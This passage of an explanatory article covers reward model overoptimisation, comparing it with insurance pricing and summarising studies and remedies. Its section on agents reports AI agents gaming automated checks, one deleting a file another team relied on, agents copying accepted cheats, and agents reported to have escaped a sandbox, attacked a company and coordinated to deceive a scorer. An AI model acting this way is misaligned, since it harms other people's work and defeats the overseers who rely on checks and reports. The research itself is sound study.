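A similar pattern appeared with the £1,000 customer whose price sensitivity was −5 instead of −3. As the insurer raised her price, its forecast profit kept rising, while the true expected profit peaked and then fell.

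### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early systematic measurement of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the answers with the gold model.

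They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the language model's answers had drifted from those of the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score:

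best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β how quickly errors in the score undo it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would be 0.75 with six answers, peak at 1.00 with about 150, and fall back to 0.75 with about 22,000.

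Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before it did harm. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times did not. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked after almost the same amount of drift.

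Noise in the scores can explain a disappointing result, through the optimiser's curse, but not a decline in true quality. If true quality and the errors both follow bell curves, each extra point of score brings w points of true quality on average, where w is the fraction in the shrinkage formula for price sensitivity. Quality would then rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

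The gold model itself only imitates human judgement. One of the test questions was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 1,000, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored much higher than the sponge and the gold model scored much lower. But from 30,000 it picked an answer about a pothole, and the gold model scored that 0.55, above the sponge. The experiment measures how far the small reward model departs from the gold model, so it leaves out any gap between the gold model and what people want.

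### Newer models and partial remedies

AI training now often uses a language model to judge answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained open-weight Qwen3 models to answer medical and scientific questions. A judge that was cheap to run scored each answer by the share of listed criteria it met, such as being well organised. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company marked the models' answers to a separate set of questions.

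In the medical run, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If the stronger judge were merely too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have started falling while the weaker judge's kept rising.

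Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying the same ones. With this change, the science run ended at about 53%. But stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a better model than the final one from either run. A developer needs an independent judge to know when to stop, and the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much to use as the cheap one.

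Whether an imperfect score leads to this decline depends on whether its errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same rise and fall across training methods and model sizes, and calls it inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among answers. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them correctly, so it does no harm. Likewise, the insurer that overestimated every renewal probability by a tenth still found the best price.

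A common precaution is to subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early and gave no better quality for a given amount of drift. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) notes that the penalty also holds back useful changes.

A limit on drift can also fail if a few answers have enormous score errors, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) mentions. Suppose the reward model overrates one answer by 10,000 points, and the starting model would give that answer once in a billion times. If training raises its probability to one in a thousand, the average score rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. The paper proposes replacing the score with the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference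 answer. That probability can't exceed 1, so the same change would raise the average by at most 0.001.

How much drift to allow depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They derived a rule for the best achievable improvement:

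improvement grows in proportion to √(the smaller of K and log M)

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons. Allowing K to grow faster than log M therefore brings more risk without more benefit. By this rule, 500 times as much data, an increase from 600 comparisons to 300,000, supports only about 40% more improvement. The measured peaks fitted the predicted dependence on M closely, though for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the rule with human judgements or by training the language model itself.

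Another remedy is to average several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, if the models' errors are unbiased, averaging brings the result closer to the best possible one, and the shortfall shrinks as the square root of the number of models. In practice the models often share errors, which averaging doesn't remove, just as shrinkage doesn't remove them in pricing. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of four language models while training a model to solve school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the average judgement kept rising.

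Too much caution can also lower performance. Wang and colleagues tried pessimistic optimisation, which judges the language model by its worst plausible reward. Its gold score peaked at 0.79, against 1.20 and 1.27 for two standard training methods. Minimising the largest plausible decision loss instead gave a score of 1.43. This method compares the language model with the best available model under the same plausible reward, so it doesn't reject an option merely because every option would do badly in that case.

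### Agents that cheat

Many language models now work as agents that carry out tasks by running programs and changing files. Developers often train them on tasks with automated checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. An agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 models do this in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results for models across the range.

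| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences in rank mean little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates don't measure how often agents cheat in everyday work.

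The mechanism is partly the same as in pricing, where an optimiser settles on prices for which the model is too optimistic. If a shortcut passes the check during training, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to use it. NIST, the American standards agency, warns that models may learn such strategies in training and use them again during evaluation.

But Gray Swan's test measures what a trained agent does, not how it came to do it. Some of the cheating has little to do with errors in a learned score. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The instruction to free up space left out something that mattered, which is closer to an insurer choosing the wrong objective than to the optimiser's curse.

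Agents can also copy cheating from each other without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, with no earlier work to look at, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted.

An agent can also interfere with the check itself, whereas a pricing optimiser can only choose prices, so it can't alter the insurer's accounts. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages about how to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for deliberate manipulation and warned that their formulas might fail once models became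 capable of it.

### Why answers are harder to check than prices

An insurer that can charge a customer any whole number of pounds from £800 to £1,200 has 401 options. It can test prices across that range and assume that £1,001 will have nearly the same effect as £1,000. A language model writing a 100-word answer from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10^470 possible answers, and changing one word can make a correct answer wrong. No set of human comparisons can cover more than a tiny fraction of these answers.

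An insurer with 100,000 customers also has a vast number of possible combinations of prices. But the profit from each customer depends mainly on her own price, so the insurer can learn about each price separately and add up the results. This doesn't work for the words of an answer, because the effect of each word depends on the others.

For the same reason, a developer gets little help from off-policy evaluation, which in pricing reuses records of customers who happened to receive the new price. A newly trained language model will rarely reproduce exactly a long answer that people have already judged. The developer usually has to collect new judgements and retrain the reward model. This slows the decline, but the gains get smaller each time, according to the survey.

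New human judgements may be wrong too. An insurer that underestimates claims will eventually see the loss in its accounts, but a person who reads a persuasive false answer may never find out that it is false. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* cites evidence that training on human feedback can make incorrect answers more convincing, which misleads the people whose judgement is supposed to reveal the reward model's errors.
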